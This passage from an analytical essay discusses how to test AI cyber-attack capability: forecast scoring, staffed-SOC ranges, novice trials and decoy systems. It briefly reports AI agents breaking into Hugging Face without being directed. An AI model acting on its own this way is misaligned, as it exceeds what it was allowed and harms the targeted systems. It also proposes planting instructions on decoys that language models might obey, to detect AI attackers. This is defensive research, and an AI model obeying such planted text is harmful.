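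Descriptions of AI's current limits have also quickly proved wrong when people treated them as predictions. TechInformed quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", which described the evidence at the time. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, had told TechInformed that the absence of such attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

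Forecasts about harm are harder to judge. Ciaran Martin thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to be the end of the world, and it has not been, but almost any outcome short of catastrophe would have fitted his remark. Peter Swire expected the harm to be far below the worst case, and that has also held so far. The sceptics can fairly claim that there has been no disaster, but they have less support for the view that progress in the tests was ordinary.

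Both sides could make their future claims easier to score by giving probabilities. For example, each could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, an organisation with a staffed security operations centre will publish evidence that an AI agent took over its network without human direction. Suppose a worried expert says 80% and a sceptic says 10%. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, the worried expert scores 0.04 and the sceptic 0.81. If it does not, they score 0.64 and 0.01 respectively. Comparing their scores on twenty such questions would show whose judgement to trust, since a single result would prove little.

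They would also need to agree on what to measure. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating them.

### Studies that would separate the positions

The two sides expect different results from several possible studies:

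| Study | What people who see tests as early warning should expect | What sceptical practitioners should expect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range with a staffed SOC | Takeovers in a substantial share of runs, especially at night | The team stops nearly every attack | AISI announced plans in April for ranges with real-time incident response |
| Separate starts outside and inside the network | Starting outside costs time but seldom prevents a takeover | Most outside runs fail at the boundary | AISI plans this for the next Zero Energy |
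| Randomised trial of human attackers | Novices with agents complete attacks that others cannot | AI helps mainly with the first steps | RAND has finished a trial with 2025 models |
| Decoy systems | More and more long intrusions that adapt to the target | Mostly mass password guessing | Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend it |
| Incident reports that state the evidence of AI use | AI ran whole stages of many serious attacks | AI mostly sped up familiar methods | Britain plans compulsory reporting of serious attacks |

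To test attacks against a staffed security operations center (SOC), evaluators would hire several security teams to watch a cyber range for some weeks while simulated employees generated ordinary traffic. The teams would know that an attack might come, but not when. AI agents would carry out some attacks and human red teams others, and some weeks would be quiet so that the evaluators could also count false alarms. For each attack, they would record the times of the first alert, first response and containment, and whether the attacker had already reached its goal.

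The human attackers provide a baseline for interpreting the result. If agents and skilled people both succeed in 40% of attacks, the defences are weak against any competent intruder. Using several teams of defenders would show how much the outcome depends on their skill. The experiment by Barbieri and colleagues is a reason to vary the monitoring tools too.

Even 20 attacks could change minds. If agents succeeded in eight, the 95% interval for their true success rate would run from 19% to 64%, with the low end far above what a confident sceptic would accept. If all 20 failed, the interval would still reach 17%. Those failures would be good news for a single company, but a success rate well below 17% could be enough for a criminal group with a thousand targets.

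Testing a model from both outside and inside a network would measure initial access separately from the rest of the attack. If a model succeeded in all 12 runs from inside and in three of 12 from outside, the network boundary would be stopping about three quarters of its attacks. But a test range without employees leaves out phishing, so the success rate from outside would probably be too low. Evaluators could add simulated staff who sometimes open attachments, but the result would then depend partly on how often the evaluators had them do so.

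A new trial could randomly assign novices to use ordinary hacking tools, a chatbot or an agent. This would show whether the agent or just the newer model explains the difference between RAND's two studies. RAND's trial found an 18-point rise in completions among novices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of the same size, from 20% to 38%, researchers would need about 100 people in each group, or 300 novices in total. The earlier trial had 157 participants of all skill levels. Aguirre and colleagues want such work to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

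Trials also go out of date quickly. RAND published its trial in late May, when publicly available agents could already solve the same challenges. A standing pool of volunteers and a fixed set of tasks would let researchers repeat the trial with each generation of models. Murray and colleagues note, however, that nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers attacking espionage targets.

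A decoy is a system with no legitimate users, so almost anyone who logs in is an intruder. Researchers could place hundreds of them online, some with old software and others with a leaked password, and record every command. They could also leave written instructions on each machine that a script would ignore but a language model might follow, which would help tell the two apart. They should first attack the decoys with their own AI agents to learn how many they fail to recognise. If they recognised 60% of them, they could roughly correct later counts for the agents they missed. The results would show how common AI-run attacks are among intruders who search widely for targets, and how soon after its release a new open-weight model is used in such attacks.

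Reports of real attacks would be more useful if investigators explained why they believed AI was involved, which stages it carried out, whether a person approved the main decisions, and what stopped the attack. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that security analysts and AI developers build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI models to malicious activity. Britain's planned reporting rules could supply many cases for such a database if the forms covered the details above. Agencies could then list AI involvement as "unknown" when the victim had no evidence either way.
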